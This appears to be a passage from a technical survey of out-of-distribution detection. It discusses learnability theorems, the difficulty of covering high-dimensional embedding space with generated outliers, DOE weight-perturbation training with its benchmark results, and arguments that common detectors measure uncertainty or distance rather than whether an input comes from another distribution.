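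Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar data and outliers never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for detector classes of limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) remove the restriction on complexity and let the amount of data depend on the pair of familiar and outlier distributions. Even then, when half of the inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an average error below 25% for every pair.

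Outliers could all fall in a small gap between the training examples, so a detector that accepts inputs in such gaps might accept every outlier. Accepting only the exact training examples would avoid this, but the detector would then reject almost every new input from the training distribution.

Learning becomes possible again if the algorithm knows a minimum distance τ between familiar data and outliers. It accepts everything within τ of a training example, since no outlier can be that close. With τ = 0.2 and training examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.85, it accepts everything from 0 to 1.05, so it rejects real outliers that start at 1.1. As the number of examples grows, the accepted region expands to include almost all familiar inputs. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, a fixed amount of data is enough for every pair.

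When the familiar data and the outliers don't overlap, Garov and Chaudhuri show that a known limit on how abruptly the density of either can change has a similar effect, because little probability can then lie right at the edge. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but even a small CIFAR colour image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so the guarantee may require far more data than anyone could collect.

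Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to common evaluation measures and again find impossibility theorems and conditions for success. These theorems concern guarantees across a family of distributions, so they don't imply that a given detector will fail on a given set of outliers, and many detectors do succeed on benchmarks.

### Surrounding the data in many dimensions

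Even with a known gap, covering the familiar region can take an enormous number of examples. If familiar data fill a cube with sides of 1 and τ is 0.1, each training example covers no more than a cube with sides of 0.2. Covering the whole region then takes at least 5 examples in one dimension, about 10 million in ten dimensions, and more than 10⁴⁴ in the 64 dimensions of GOLD's embeddings. Real embeddings occupy much less than a full cube, so the true number is smaller by an unknown amount.

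Generated outliers face the same problem from the other side. Suppose a method places 10,000 of them in random directions around the data, and a real outlier lies in some other random direction. The typical angle between the real outlier and the closest generated one is:

| Dimensions | Angle to the closest of 10,000 outliers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01° |
| 64 | 63° |
| 512 | 80° |

In two dimensions the samples form a closed ring, which is why plots of such methods look convincing, but in 512 dimensions the closest sample is almost at right angles to the real outlier. Vernekar and colleagues found gaps in the coverage of GAN outliers even in two dimensions, and this calculation shows that spreading samples evenly doesn't close the gaps in higher dimensions.

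A detector can still reject a real outlier in a direction the generated outliers don't cover if outliers in other directions constrain its boundary there. The ball in ATOM's model has only a centre and a radius, so outliers in some directions also constrain it in others. A neural network is far more flexible, so it can follow the data more closely, but outliers in one direction constrain its boundary less in others.

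Even for the ball, coverage matters a great deal. ATOM's proof assumes that the useful outliers surround the data, with a density that is everywhere at least some fixed fraction of an even spread. If the useful outliers are spread perfectly evenly and make up a tenth of the collection, the 10,000-dimensional example needs on the order of 100,000 outliers. If they are uneven, the sufficient number in the proof contains the factor exp(C · γ⁴). With γ² = 10, this factor exceeds 10⁴³ even for C = 1, and the proof requires C to be large. The proof shows only that this many outliers are sufficient, so fewer may be enough in practice.

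Filling in the space between familiar examples doesn't solve the problem either. Garov and Chaudhuri consider familiar data with 99% of points on a circle and 1% inside it. A detector that accepts only points between its training examples accepts at most 1% of new familiar inputs, however many examples it has seen. A high-dimensional Gaussian is similar because nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell.

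### Searching for the worst outliers

If even coverage isn't possible, a method can search for the outliers that the detector handles worst. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) does this with distributional-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE), which perturbs the network's weights and leaves the images unchanged.

Changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the input. If a network multiplies its input by 2, an outlier at 0.5 gives an output of 1. Raising the weight to 2.4 gives 1.2, the original network's output for an outlier at 0.6. In a deep network, perturbing every layer amounts to a much more complicated transformation of the input. The method is "implicit" because it never produces the transformed outliers.

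Each training step starts with a batch of real outliers and works as follows:

1. Find a small change to the weights that makes the network's regret on the outliers as large as possible. Regret is the outlier loss minus the lowest loss that any network of the same kind could reach on the same transformed outliers.
2. Compute the outlier loss with the changed weights and the usual classification loss with the original ones.
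3. Update the original weights to lower both.

Using regret instead of the loss keeps the search away from outliers that no network could handle well. Calculating the exact regret requires too much computation, so DOE estimates it from the size of a gradient and takes a single step towards a higher value.

FPR95 was as follows, in per cent. The nearest-neighbour detector KNN involves no outlier training:

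| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 34.6 | 50.2 | 64.8 |
| VOS | 31.6 | 73.4 | 87.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 12.4 | 45.7 | 73.8 |
| DOE | 5.2 | 25.4 | 59.8 |

DOE made much better use of the same real outliers than plain outlier exposure did. On CIFAR-100, however, random changes to the weights, without any search, achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, lowering FPR95 to 32.5%. Adversarial training gave an FPR95 of 45.2%, hardly better than outlier exposure. The DOE team attributes this to the limited variety of outliers that small additive changes can produce.

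The theory behind DOE shows that, under certain conditions, the transformed outliers follow a different distribution from the originals, but not that they are closer to the outliers the detector will encounter. The method also doesn't check that a transformed outlier still differs from the familiar data. The DOE paper assumes that it does, because the objective contains no term that pulls outliers towards familiar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DOE still accepted 41.6% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar.

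DOE therefore widens the coverage of a real outlier collection but still needs one. Its lead over VOS is weak evidence about generated outliers in general, because VOS works without real outliers.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Placing generated outliers better can't help if real outliers have the same embeddings as familiar inputs, because any boundary that rejects the real outliers also rejects familiar data. Li and colleagues, whose network could not distinguish dogs from cats, looked for the same problem in networks trained on ImageNet by training a linear classifier on the embeddings of familiar images and real outliers. Ordinary detectors don't have access to real outliers.

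Even this classifier made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from new classes. With the largest network tested, which was pre-trained on internet images, its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect. The team calls this error irreducible, but has shown this only for linear classifiers on fixed embeddings. GOLD and outlier exposure change the embeddings during training, which could separate real outliers from in-distribution images, but only if rejecting the training outliers requires features that also distinguish the real ones.

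The features that reveal outliers often differ from one kind of outlier to another. Li and colleagues measured distances using only the directions in embedding space that best revealed a particular set of outliers, which raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. We can't tell in advance from generated outliers which directions will matter.

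More broadly, they argue that people want to know whether an input comes from another distribution, but most detectors measure something else. Detectors based on embeddings measure whether the input is far from the training data, and those based on logits measure whether the network's class prediction is uncertain.

A network has good reason to be unsure about an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes, even though the photograph is familiar. AUROC for separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. A network can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was so confident on two other text datasets that FPR95 exceeded 90% on both.

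The team thinks outlier exposure doesn't resolve this, because the network can still predict only familiar classes. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, it improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10% across the datasets they tested. WOODS similarly lost accuracy on corrupted digits.

Adding a class for outliers addresses the problem more directly, but how well it works depends on the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

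Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not be the best outlier detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and outliers follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data scores inputs as less familiar the further they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, scores larger numbers as less familiar and reaches 92.1%. If the outliers were centred at −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9%, so choosing the better detector requires information about where the outliers are.

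The detector needs the ratio between the density of the outliers and that of the familiar data. A classifier trained to separate familiar data from generated outliers learns this ratio, but with the density of the generated outliers in place of that of the real ones. This partly meets the objection, since the detector no longer relies on uncertainty about familiar classes. But the ratio leads to the right decisions about real outliers only where the generated ones are a good enough substitute. In the example above, training outliers centred at 4 would produce the same ranking as real ones centred at 2, whereas training outliers centred at −2 would reverse it.

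Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works if its examples represent the outliers expected in use, but that this is often unrealistic. Six months earlier, Garov and Chaudhuri were more optimistic about existing detectors, which they suggest may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between familiar data and outliers. If so, detectors that do well on benchmarks may do worse where that gap is smaller.
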